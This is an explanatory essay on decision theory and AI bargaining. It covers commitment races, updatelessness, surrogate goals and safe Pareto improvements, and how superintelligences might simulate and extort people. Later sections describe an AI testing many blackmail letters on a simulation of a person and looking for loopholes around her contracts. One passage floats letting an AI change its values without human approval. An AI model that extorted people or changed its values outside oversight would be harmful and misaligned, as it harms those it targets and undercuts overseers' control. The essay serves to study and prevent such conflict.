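Gibbard also shows that being able to read each other's programs may not help. In *ampeh*, a game played by Ghanaian girls, one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid it. If two robots play and can read each other's programs, they can't both predict each other in time to respond, because then one would always match and the other would always prevent it. Chicken has no such contradiction, since one driver can correctly predict that the other will go straight, and swerve in response. But even with complete information about each other's code, the drivers can't tell from it which of them should swerve.

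Reading each other's code can even make things worse. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises earlier results on agents who could simulate each other. These agents cooperated more when distrust was the only obstacle, but in other cases they used the simulations to make new threats.

### Does an updateless agent need to avoid information?

Martín Soto, who had worked on updatelessness with Demski, argued in February 2024 that the problem is built into the theory. An agent that responds to what it learns can avoid a crash by swerving when it sees that the other driver won't, but another agent can exploit that response. The agent can prevent this by not responding to what it learns, but its choice then depends entirely on its earlier beliefs.

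The earlier an updateless agent fixes its policy, the less it knows when it does so. Soto describes a player who starts to think about whether to be aggressive, realises that further thought might reveal something that would weaken its position, and commits immediately. The player has maximised expected value according to its beliefs at that moment, but it may have formed those beliefs in three seconds.

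Soto argues that the player can't solve this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because the procedure for deciding would itself have to depend on something. If it depends on what the player has learned about the opponent, the opponent can exploit that. Otherwise, the player has decided in advance which facts to use, just as before.

Yudkowsky objected that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent terrified of information. He argued that updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by what it learns, because the agent responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. It can therefore learn anything it likes. He thought information could harm such an agent only if somebody deliberately punished it for knowing something, and that whoever did so should end up worse off.

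Soto accepted the correction. He had exaggerated for a lay audience, and an updateless agent may decide in advance to let its actions depend on some later discovery. But it still has to decide which discoveries should count. Letting more count helps it respond well to some opponents but lets others exploit it, and no rule can set the balance without beliefs about which opponents it will meet. Two agents with different beliefs may therefore choose incompatible policies, even if both are willing to learn.

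Yudkowsky is right that a driver who follows UDT can safely look at the other car, because her policy already specifies what she will do if she sees that its steering wheel is missing. But the other driver has a policy too, and if both policies are to go straight, looking won't help either of them.

One reader asked how two updateless agents could race. An agent that calculates its best policy is only discovering what its algorithm was always going to output, so neither agent decides first, however long the calculation takes. Soto agreed that this is strange, but neither agent knows the answer until it finishes calculating. Before then, each may believe that if it stops thinking and turns aggressive now, the other will probably notice and yield, which gives it a reason to hurry.

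More broadly, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences will be clever enough not to waste value by fighting. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing Go against a copy of yourself than against a human. A machine that gets better at Go beats humans more easily, but not its copy, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate, but they will also find better ways to get a slightly larger share. Coordination might improve faster, so they won't necessarily fail, but one can't infer from their intelligence alone that they will succeed.

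### Reconsidering a hasty commitment

If agents are likely to commit before they have thought of everything, they might at least be able to repair their mistakes. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call this idea open-minded updatelessness, and their paper *Open-minded updatelessness* works it out in another game of Chicken. A driver called Alice faces a perfect predictor, who moves first. Her payoff is -10 if they crash, -1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and 0 if he swerves and she goes straight.

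If the predictor always does what is best for him, Alice should adopt a policy of going straight whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve. But he might be "crazy", meaning that he goes straight whatever her policy is. If the prior probability of this is *c*, she loses 10*c* on average with a policy of always going straight, and 1 with a policy of swerving when he goes straight. She should swerve if *c* is above 10%. With Samin's payoffs, where she gains 5 if he swerves and loses 100 in a crash, the threshold falls to about 5.7%.

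Now suppose that Alice chose her policy without considering that a predictor could be crazy, and thinks of it only after she sees him go straight. A closed-minded agent would keep to the original policy and crash. An open-minded one asks what probability she would have given to crazy predictors at the beginning, had she thought of them, and then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice decides that it should have been one half, she would lose 5 on average by keeping to the old policy and 1 by swerving.

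Her new prior includes a possibility she had overlooked, but she still weighs it as if she had not yet seen what he did. So she can reconsider without becoming someone who always swerves when another driver goes straight.

But an ordinary predictor can exploit this. He foresees that if he goes straight, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he goes straight and she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always be both safe from this trick and optimal according to her improved prior. They prefer optimality, which seems sensible in Alice's case because the only way to be safe from the trick is to crash into every crazy predictor she meets.

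Open-mindedness helps with commitments that go wrong through oversight. If Kokotajlo's first AGI had never heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it could ask what it would have committed to if it had known others might use that standard, and it might well have chosen something less likely to start a war. But an agent that knew about both standards and thought its opponents would probably back down has overlooked nothing. DiGiovanni makes the same distinction and concludes that open-mindedness removes the foolish commitments but not the incentive to make incompatible demands.

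An open-minded agent might even want to give up its ability to reconsider. Macé and colleagues point out that others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. If so, both sides could again race to fix their policies first. A year later, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argued for open-mindedness, starting from a counterfactual mugging repeated on a single coin toss. Soto sees open-mindedness as a way to find out which partial commitments are reasonably safe, but doesn't think it removes the underlying conflict.

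### Ignoring observations but not calculations

One of Soto's readers proposed a simpler compromise, in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but responds normally to anything it works out by calculation.

Suppose the predictor in a counterfactual mugging bases his bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is even, instead of tossing a coin. A fully updateless agent that hasn't calculated the digit may want a policy that covers both possibilities, even though only one is mathematically possible. If calculating the digit would change how it acts, it has a reason not to calculate it. An agent that follows the compromise would accept whatever it calculated, so it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money on such bets, but the reader doubted they would come up often.

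Soto objected, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that no sharp line separates truths of reasoning from truths of observation, though he allowed that superintelligences might all draw the line in the same place for practical purposes. He worried more that other agents might not accept the compromise, since an agent could safely adopt it only if it were fairly sure that everyone else would too.

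This worry is serious in Chicken between programs. If Alice can read her opponent's source code, she can calculate what he will do. Under the compromise she has to treat the result as settled, so if she calculates that he will go straight, her best response is to swerve. An opponent who knows this has a strong reason to commit before he calculates anything about her. She can protect herself by making a separate commitment first, as the reader suggested, but she then has to choose it early, with little information, which the compromise was meant to avoid.

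### A minute to take it back

The Boomerang protocol approaches the problem from outside the agents. It is named after a steering wheel that comes back to the driver who threw it out. Everyone registers commitments with a shared authority, perhaps a blockchain such as Ethereum or a powerful international body, and the authority applies these rules:

1. A commitment stays provisional for a fixed time, say one minute, and the agent may withdraw it during that time.
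2. Before the minute is up, the agent submits a sealed decision about whether to withdraw, and reveals it only after the deadline. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes final first.

Suppose Alice commits to going straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before noticing her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice decides not to, so her commitment becomes final and Bob's is withdrawn in time for him to swerve.

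This works because the rules let only the second driver make a conditional decision, so both know who is supposed to give way. Bob also gains nothing by sealing an unconditional decision to go straight, provided Alice can't tell what he has sealed. Under either decision he goes straight if she withdraws, but only the conditional one avoids a crash if she doesn't.

A further rule lets them bargain. In the protocol's example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and the one who swerves loses 20 by ending up in a shrubbery. Bob could offer to publicly admit that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. He would lose only 1, and she would get 11. To make this possible, he lets Alice make her earlier decision depend on his later one.

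The protocol still rewards whoever is quicker at the start. It also works only if agents can't make equally convincing commitments somewhere else, and according to the proposal, persuading everyone to use one system would be the hardest part. Bob might refuse to back down in order to build a ruthless reputation for later games. He could also pay a trusted third party to seal his decision not to withdraw, and tell Alice what he decided. Nobody could prove the decision early, so nobody could cancel his commitment, but Alice might still believe him.

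Sealing a decision would not hide it from a superintelligence that could predict it without reading it. If Alice can foresee what Bob will put in the envelope, he again has a reason to be the kind of driver who won't withdraw, and they are back in the original race.

### Committing without looking

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that agents don't need to rush to commit. According to the post, an agent can take as long as it likes to choose its commitment, provided it finishes before simulating the other side. If both sides commit before simulating each other, neither gains by threatening the other, because the threat arrives too late to influence anyone.

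They might still make incompatible demands, so the post adds a penalty that grows with the overlap. Two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each leaves the other no more than 49%, and then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with *x* per cent, then

*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*)

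and *x* is 47. They waste 6% of the pie, which is a tolerable price for a misunderstanding. The extra penalty, like the one in Yudkowsky's rule for unfair bargains, keeps greedy claims from being free.

But the waste grows quickly. Under the same rule, two agents who each claim 55% get 35% each, and two who each claim 60% get 20% each. If both claim two-thirds, they destroy the whole pie. The post assumes that superintelligences can guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this, which is much the same as assuming that their prior beliefs agree.

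Its author soon became less confident. On 13 April the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced before it had committed. Three days later the author described a flaw they called potentially fatal. An agent might add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who had locked in an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. This would avoid a destructive fight, and it couldn't encourage such demands because the people making them didn't know the agent would yield. But if enough agents reason like this, locking in an extreme demand without first considering the opponent's policy becomes the winning strategy after all.

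A commenter proposed a solution. As with the rocks marked "$9", refusing punishes whoever decided to lock in the demand, and even a simple agent may be able to guess roughly how others will react. If so, the exception does encourage more rocks, and agents should leave it out. The post's author thought this might be a better account than the original, but was no longer certain that the races end fairly.

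A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that a well-designed penalty can stop a small disagreement from turning into a disaster. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) pursues a similar aim in a version of Chicken. The drivers agree beforehand that whenever they would both have gone straight, they will crash only some of the time.

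## A threat aimed at a substitute target: surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Two drivers who agree to crash only some of the time make disagreement less harmful, but they still haven't settled who should swerve. Similarly, if people will keep threatening a target of extortion and she will sometimes refuse, she can try to ensure that any threat they carry out hits something she doesn't mind losing.

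Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. The center studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless the agent pulls out of the local market. Suppose Bob had already made his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refused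 and she burned it, Bob would lose nothing.

Suppose an extorter demands 10 from a target whose agent yields 80% of the time. If he carried out the original threat, he would lose 5 and she would lose 100. If he carried out the substitute threat, he would still lose 5 but she would lose only 1, although her agent treats it as a loss of 100.

| | He expects to gain | She expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
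| Original threat | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 |
| Substitute threat | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 |

The target still hands over 8 on average, so a surrogate goal doesn't deter anyone. But it reduces what the target loses by refusing from 20 to 0.2, which makes it useful alongside the probabilistic policy. Under that policy, a letter sent anyway cost the owner of the customer files about $137,000 on average. If an executed threat cost her $2,000 instead of $200,000, her average loss would be less than $5,000.

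### Getting the extorter to switch

In the table, the extorter has no reason to prefer the substitute threat. The target could give him one by making her agent yield slightly less often to the original threat, but then an extorter who had never heard of surrogate goals would meet more refusals and do more real damage. She could instead choose a substitute that costs him a little less to carry out. If it cost him 4, his expected payoff would be 7.2 and he would switch.

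She shouldn't make his loss from carrying out the substitute threat much smaller than that. If he would lose 5 by carrying out a threat, it is worth making only if she yields more than a third of the time. If he would lose only 1, it is worth making if she yields more than one time in 11, so a substitute that is too easy to threaten attracts extorters who would otherwise have left her alone. His loss also includes the legal risk and the discomfort of acting against his scruples. Someone who wouldn't dare publish stolen files might be willing to threaten to burn some cash.

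Oesterheld and Riché's group tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Instructing the model to treat the two alike worked much less well than two other methods. One was to fine-tune GPT-3.5, now an old model, on its own responses to ordinary threats. In the other, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a substitute threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and finally responded to the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals.

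The fresh context matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less likely to give in. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. Bob wouldn't want his agent to stop strangers from burning money when nobody had threatened him.

### Better whatever the delegates do

A surrogate goal is one case of a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines these improvements for players who leave their decisions to delegates. In the paper's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert with the army's backing or hold back. If both commissions demand it, the countries go to war. Neither parliament can predict what the commissions will do.

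The parliaments could tell the commissions to leave the armies at home and send only their country's leader to make any demand. If both leaders demand the desert, nobody fights. But the parliaments would also get the commissions to treat this outcome as if it were war, perhaps by cutting their pay if it happens.

| | With armies, the countries get | Without armies, the commissions act as if they get | Without armies, the countries really get |
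|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one. An unarmed country that faced an armed one would get −5.

Now for the definition. Let *G* be the original game and *G*′ the game that the players tell their delegates to play. Π(*G*) is the outcome the delegates would reach in *G*, which the players don't know, and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s own utility, whatever she has told her delegate to care about. Then *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, for every player *i*,

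*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) with certainty.

To show that the disarmed game qualifies, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that delegates never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. In the original game, being unarmed is always worse than being armed, so the commissions would use only the armed options. Without the unarmed options, the original game has the same structure as the disarmed game, so the commissions play both in the same way. They both demand the desert in the disarmed game in exactly the cases where they would have gone to war in the original, and each country is better off by 4 in those cases and no worse off in the others.

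Suppose each commission would have made its demand a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium. The chance of war is then one in 16, and disarming raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know or agree on the probability to see that they should disarm.

Bargaining power stays the same because each commission faces the same rewards and penalties as before. If the commissions cared about what the countries actually got, each would always demand the desert, since a clash would no longer hurt. The parliaments therefore need the commissions to keep bargaining as if a clash would lead to war, even though it can't.

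This also limits what a safe improvement can achieve. A country that backs down still gets 0 while the other gets 2. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one player may get 4 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one who gets 4. Another available outcome gives each player 3, which is more than either would get on average. But no safe improvement can guarantee them 3 each, because whoever would have got 4 would be worse off.

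### Playing for the same stakes without a delegate

Players who make their own decisions can't tell themselves to fear a harmless outcome, but they may be able to change all the payoffs together. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* describes a token game in which each player writes a move on paper, they reveal their moves together, and earlier commitments determine the outcome of each pair of moves.

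In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Daring is worthwhile only for a driver who is more than 83% sure that the other will swerve. If the drivers just softened the crash to −2, that figure would drop to 60%, and they would dare more often.

They avoid this by replacing every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5. A crash then gives −2, daring alone 5, swerving alone 3 and swerving together 4. This halves all the differences between payoffs, so a driver still needs to be 83% sure that the other will swerve before daring, and no outcome is worse for anyone. When both write "dare", they crash only five times in 12. The other improvements come from a move in which the second driver concedes, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second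 would never choose this without compensation, but the first can give the second a share of the 8.

### Programs that can read each other

These agreements need a way to make one side's commitment depend on the other's. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses a move. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can implement any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium of such a game, as long as each player would have gotten at least as much from the original game as the others couldn't stop her from getting.

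That leaves open whether a player would want to submit such a program when she doesn't know what the other will submit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* takes up this question without assuming that players reach an equilibrium, or even that their beliefs about each other are accurate.

In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants can't agree, nobody meets and both principals get 0. Each principal may submit a program that insists on her favourite slot if she is confident enough that the other's program will yield.

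A renegotiation program contains the program its player would have submitted anyway. If the other player's program is also a renegotiation program, the first program computes what the two original programs would do against each other. If they would clash, and both players have named the same improvement, such as the third slot, it implements that improvement. Otherwise the result is the same as with the original programs.

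The 2024 result is that a player can switch from her original program to some renegotiation program without expecting to do worse, if she is certain that nobody will punish her for it. This means that any program that doesn't end up renegotiating with her new program must treat it just as it would have treated her original one.

The players could still disagree about which improvement to make, which would recreate their original conflict. To limit this, each program can specify a set of acceptable fallbacks, which may depend on the other program's set. Under similar assumptions, each player is willing to accept fallbacks that guarantee both players at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 each. In Chicken with Samin's payoffs, it is −1, which a driver gets by swerving alone, so two drivers who would each have lost 100 in a crash lose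 at most 1 each.

Offering this much is fairly safe because it leaves the other side no better off than if they had given in, so it gives them no extra reason to hold out. No higher guarantee is possible, because players with certain beliefs will fail to agree on anything better.

### What could stop advanced AIs from using these methods

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, expects that capable AIs will probably find these improvements without help, since everyone benefits from them, but isn't confident enough to leave it to the AIs. The stakes are high, and an early mistake could rule the methods out for good.

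An AI might bind itself to a crude demand before it has considered surrogate goals. Its developers might also block surrogate goals by accident. The agenda gives the hypothetical example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible protection against misalignment. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception that allows surrogate goals when no human can be consulted.

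The AIs also need a reason to take part. An AI that expects any war to be a harmless simulation may demand 60% of a resource instead of 50%. Others who foresee this may refuse the arrangement, even though it would make any given war less destructive. They might agree only if the AI demands the same share as it would if they hadn't taken part. But the AI could meet that condition by demanding 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to take part. A stricter condition is that it demand only what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that they would refuse.

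This is why an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If it already has the surrogate goal when it sets its demands, it stands to lose something it values if those demands provoke a threat. It has nothing at stake if it sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will protect it later.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists gaps in the 2024 result. The proof assumes that both sides commit independently and that each can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to different programs. The belief that nobody will punish renegotiation may be wrong if agents judge one another by crude signs. An agent that won't take part might bargain harder against everyone who does. The algorithm that announces sets of fallbacks also needs fixing, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which encourages the other side to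 be more aggressive.

Another problem, which Oesterheld himself has pointed out, is that an arrangement can be better for everyone than the default without being the best choice for anyone. Bob gains from a surrogate goal compared with an agent that sometimes gives in to Alice, but he might gain more from an agent that never gives in, if Alice believed that it never would. The 2024 approach tries to avoid this problem by improving on any strategy the players might start with.

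The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that only about two and a half full-time-equivalent researchers in total work on these questions.

### What a person would need

Bob can change what his agent cares about by changing its instructions or retraining it. A woman who bargains for herself can't decide to mind a stranger burning his own money as much as she minds losing her customers' data. She also can't copy the three-step method, because she can't forget that the threat is harmless.

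She doesn't strictly need the feeling. The center's agenda points out that a policy is enough, provided she gives in to the substitute threat as often as she would have given in to the real one. But she would have to follow the policy when the letter came, and hand over $10,000 to prevent a bonfire that wouldn't hurt her. Someone who follows UDT might do that. If an ordinary person yielded to the substitute only 10% of the time, the extorter in the toy example would expect to lose 3.5 by using it, so he would go back to the original threat. A substitute that cost him less to carry out would let her yield a little less often. If it cost him 1, he would do as well as before once she yielded 73% of the time.

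The owner of the customer files could hire a negotiator, which is closer to what Oesterheld and Conitzer have in mind. She might give him authority to pay, under a contract that cuts his fee by the same amount whether the ex-employee publishes the files or burns $5,000. The negotiator would then have his own reason to take a threat to burn the money seriously. But the contract is useless if she can overrule him as soon as she sees that the threat is harmless to her.

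The extorter must also learn of the arrangement in time. If the ex-employee has already made his $20,000 deposit, burning money won't release it. Had he known earlier, he could have written the deposit's terms so that it would.

The extorter also has to believe her. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld tells Filan that one person may have a vague model of how another's brain works, but has no source code to read or run. Oesterheld and Conitzer do think that a sense of fairness and an instinct for revenge credibly commit many people. Those emotions help a person convince an extorter that she will refuse or retaliate, but not that she will pay to save his banknotes.

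A superintelligence that could predict her accurately could tell whether she would really yield to the substitute threat as often as to the original. If she would, it could make the substitute threat, which is easier. If she had only announced the policy and wouldn't yield to a threat of the bonfire, it would threaten the files.

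## A person against a program that simulates her

A superintelligence may be able to predict exactly what a person will do, while she can hardly predict it. In at least one game, this imbalance can earn her nine times as much as her opponent, although it might be expected to make her the weaker bargainer.

Soares and Fallenstein take the game from a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev. The rules are almost the same as in the game against the rock marked "$9". A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. She can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, so she writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

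The numbers are right. If she writes 9, the agent gets $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing any other number. She couldn't count on more by writing 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to choose the 0 she needs.

Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that better prediction can hurt the agent. They write that the human's inability to predict UDT almost seems to give her an "epistemic high ground", or the advantage of moving first. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong discussion of the game, one participant notes that the same thing happens if one player shows their number and leaves the room before the other writes anything.

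### Why the agent writes 1

Soares and Fallenstein's agent follows a formal version of UDT that chooses by searching for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its options would lead to that outcome, and takes the first option it finds this way. This works well in retro blackmail because the blackmailer runs the agent's own algorithm, so the agent can prove that no virus will appear if it refuses.

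In Slepnev's game, the agent simulates the human and so proves that she writes 9. It can also prove that writing 1 earns it $1, but it finds no proof that any option would earn it $2 or more. The agent's search finds no connection between her number and the agent's output, because she never ran its algorithm.

Decision theorists call a similar problem "agent simulates predictor". A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave behind the $1,000 in an open box. She is slow and has only a general understanding of how the agent reasons, while the agent can simulate her in detail. The agent works out whether the closed box is full, treats that as settled, and takes both boxes. She can predict this without simulating the agent, so she leaves the closed box empty.

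In both cases, the agent could ignore what it foresees and choose as an agent without foresight might. But other people can tell that it won't, so it loses money.

### What if it always writes 5?

Suppose instead that the agent writes 5 whatever it foresees. A human who writes 9 then gets nothing, and her best number is 5. The agent could also use the probabilistic policy, which leaves room for a 9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time. The table compares these policies, with her payoff first and the agent's second.

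| She writes | Agent always makes room | Agent always writes 5 | Agent makes room some of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| 7 | $7, $3 | $0, $0 | $5.00, $2.14 |
| 9 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $5.00, $0.56 |

Writing 5 gets her $5 in every column. If she thinks the agent either always makes room or always writes 5, she should write 9 only if she is more than five-ninths (about 56%) sure that it makes room. The same threshold applies if she knows that it makes room for whatever it foresees but doubts its accuracy. The LessWrong thread works out a smaller version, with numbers from 0 to 3, in which a player can exploit a predictor that is right only slightly more than half the time.

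One commenter there asks why the agent wouldn't rewrite itself to always write 9. If the person knew it had done so, she would have to write 1, but if she only suspected it, she should still write 5 rather than 1 unless she were more than 80% sure.

But a greedy policy doesn't help the agent if she doesn't know about it, because if she writes 5 and the agent writes 9, both get nothing. A hidden policy of always writing 5 wouldn't deter her from writing 9 either. If she writes 9 and nothing about the agent's policy could have changed that, the agent should write 1 and take the dollar, as an LDT agent does with a natural rock marked "$9".

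The driver who saw a boulder coming couldn't tell whether someone had sent it, but an agent that simulates a human can see why she wrote 9. If 9 is her lucky number and she would have written it against anybody, she is like a natural rock, and the agent should give way. The woman in the story, however, writes 9 because she expects the agent to give way. An LDT agent has good reason to refuse her, provided that refusing is part of what would have led her to expect something else.

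That condition is hard to settle. A participant in the LessWrong thread objected that the human must also be a perfect predictor, since she correctly foresees that the agent will write 1. Someone replied that she only draws a general inference from the agent's reputation and doesn't run its program. But if her inference is correct because she understands how UDT agents work, she would have inferred something different had they worked differently. In that case their policy does influence her number, and they should write 5. If she would have believed the same thing regardless, their policy doesn't influence her number, and she was right only by luck.

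Most people who discuss the game agree that an ideal agent would not let itself be bullied this way. This is difficult because the agent would have to work out how a human's vague idea of UDT depends on what UDT does, which is again the problem of logical dependence.

### She can't look inside

Her advantage therefore requires an agent that treats her choice as fixed, and she can't check whether it does. She could ask which decision theory it follows, but the answer would be weak evidence. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. That result concerns what the model says about decision theories, not how it bargains, but it suggests that a person can't rely on what an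 earlier version of a system told her.

Cruder checks may help. On his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan discusses a tournament between short JavaScript programs and says that simple checks on another program's text can be better than nothing when you can't do much computation on it. A person could similarly look at how an AI has treated other people who made high demands. If it has always given way, she has some reason to write 9, although an AI that cares about its reputation would also have noticed that people can check its record.

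A superintelligence might also have options besides writing a number. The LessWrong thread mentions an old puzzle about playing Chicken with God, who foresees that you won't swerve and therefore has to swerve himself. One participant concludes that if there is a God, he doesn't play Chicken, or he changes the payoffs. A machine might similarly be able to talk to her first, offer her something else or decline to play, but the game's rules exclude all of these options.

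### When simulation hurts the simulator

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies one-sided simulation more generally. One player may give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then best-responds. The paper's commitment game shows how this can backfire. The simulator chooses up or down, and the person it can simulate chooses left or right. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

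| | She chooses left | She chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, she chooses left, because left gives her a higher payoff than right whatever the simulator does. The simulator can infer this, so it chooses down and gets 2, while she gets 1. Now suppose it can simulate her without reducing its own payoff. If she expects it to, she does better by choosing right. The simulation shows this choice, so the simulator chooses up, and she gets 2 while it gets 1.

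The original outcome is still an equilibrium, but it is fragile and disappears if somebody pays the simulator to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that the ability to simulate can harm the player who has it, even when using it is free and voluntary.

In Chicken, letting one driver simulate the other leaves only the equilibrium in which the simulated driver goes straight and the simulator swerves. It removes the equilibrium in which they do the reverse and the one in which both choose at random. The simulator could still be better off if the two would otherwise have chosen at random and sometimes crashed.

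Having someone simulate you can also leave you worse off. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. In another of the paper's examples, two people could start a profitable business, but one of them would have to protect their savings with a password. If the other could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money, so she refuses to start the business. But where distrust is the only obstacle to a deal, easy simulation can leave both better off, as it did for the hitchhiker whose driver could read her face.

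All these results assume that the simulator gives the best response to whatever it learns. Kovařík and colleagues make this assumption to keep a first study simple, and say that it limits how widely their results apply. The assumption matters a great deal here because an agent that chooses a policy in advance might not give the best response. In the commitment game, it could choose down even after foreseeing that she would choose right, which would leave both players with nothing. If she expected that, she would go back to choosing left.

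A person can also limit what a simulator learns. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines a simulator that learns the odds of each of the other player's moves but not which one she will make. A person could put a superintelligence in this position by rolling a physical die to choose her move, if the superintelligence couldn't predict the roll.

Randomizing helps her when she wants to hide her choice. Suppose she picks a number from 1 to 10, and loses a dollar if the simulator guesses it but wins a dollar if it doesn't. A simulator that can predict her exact choice wins every time, but if she picks by rolling a ten-sided die and it can't predict the roll, it wins one time in ten.

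In Slepnev's game, though, she wants the agent to predict her choice. If she randomizes between 9 and 5, an agent that gives the best response to her odds will write 1 only if she writes 9 at least 80% of the time. Even then, she would do better by always writing 9.

### What refusal requires of her

Writing 9 is a demand, whereas someone facing extortion is in the agent's position of receiving one. Suppose a superintelligence that can simulate the owner of the customer files considers sending her a threat. A policy of refusal protects her only if she would keep to it when the threat arrived, the superintelligence can read the policy, and its forecast depends on the policy, so that choosing to refuse makes a threat less likely.

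The requirement she can meet best is being easy to read. Simulating her shows whether she would pay, even without a contract or a known temper as evidence. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a program's owner might share fake source code, or change the real code after sharing it. She can't easily do either with her brain. But if she would give in, the simulation shows that just as clearly.

Keeping to the policy is harder. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who is certain she follows FDT and holds this fixed in every possibility she considers. A person has no such certainty. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a particular choice, which is an ordinary matter of fact. That fits a human better, because she can ask whether she is the kind of person who refuses. But the simulator may predict the answer before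 she knows it. If it predicts well and writes to her, she has to take seriously the possibility that she will pay.

A simulator can also test its letters before it sends one. Suppose she would refuse any given letter 999 times in 1,000. That would protect her well against a human blackmailer, who can't try out his wording on her first. But a superintelligence could test 1,000 versions on a simulation of her, with different arguments, deadlines and sums. If her chances of giving in to each were independent, it would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked. Her policy therefore has to hold against the most persuasive letter anyone could write to her, even if it arrives on the day she is most likely to give in.

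An outside device can help her refuse to pay. The contract that made her forfeit $300,000 if she ever paid would still bind her if her resolve failed. But a superintelligence would look for a way around it, such as a payment its wording didn't cover.

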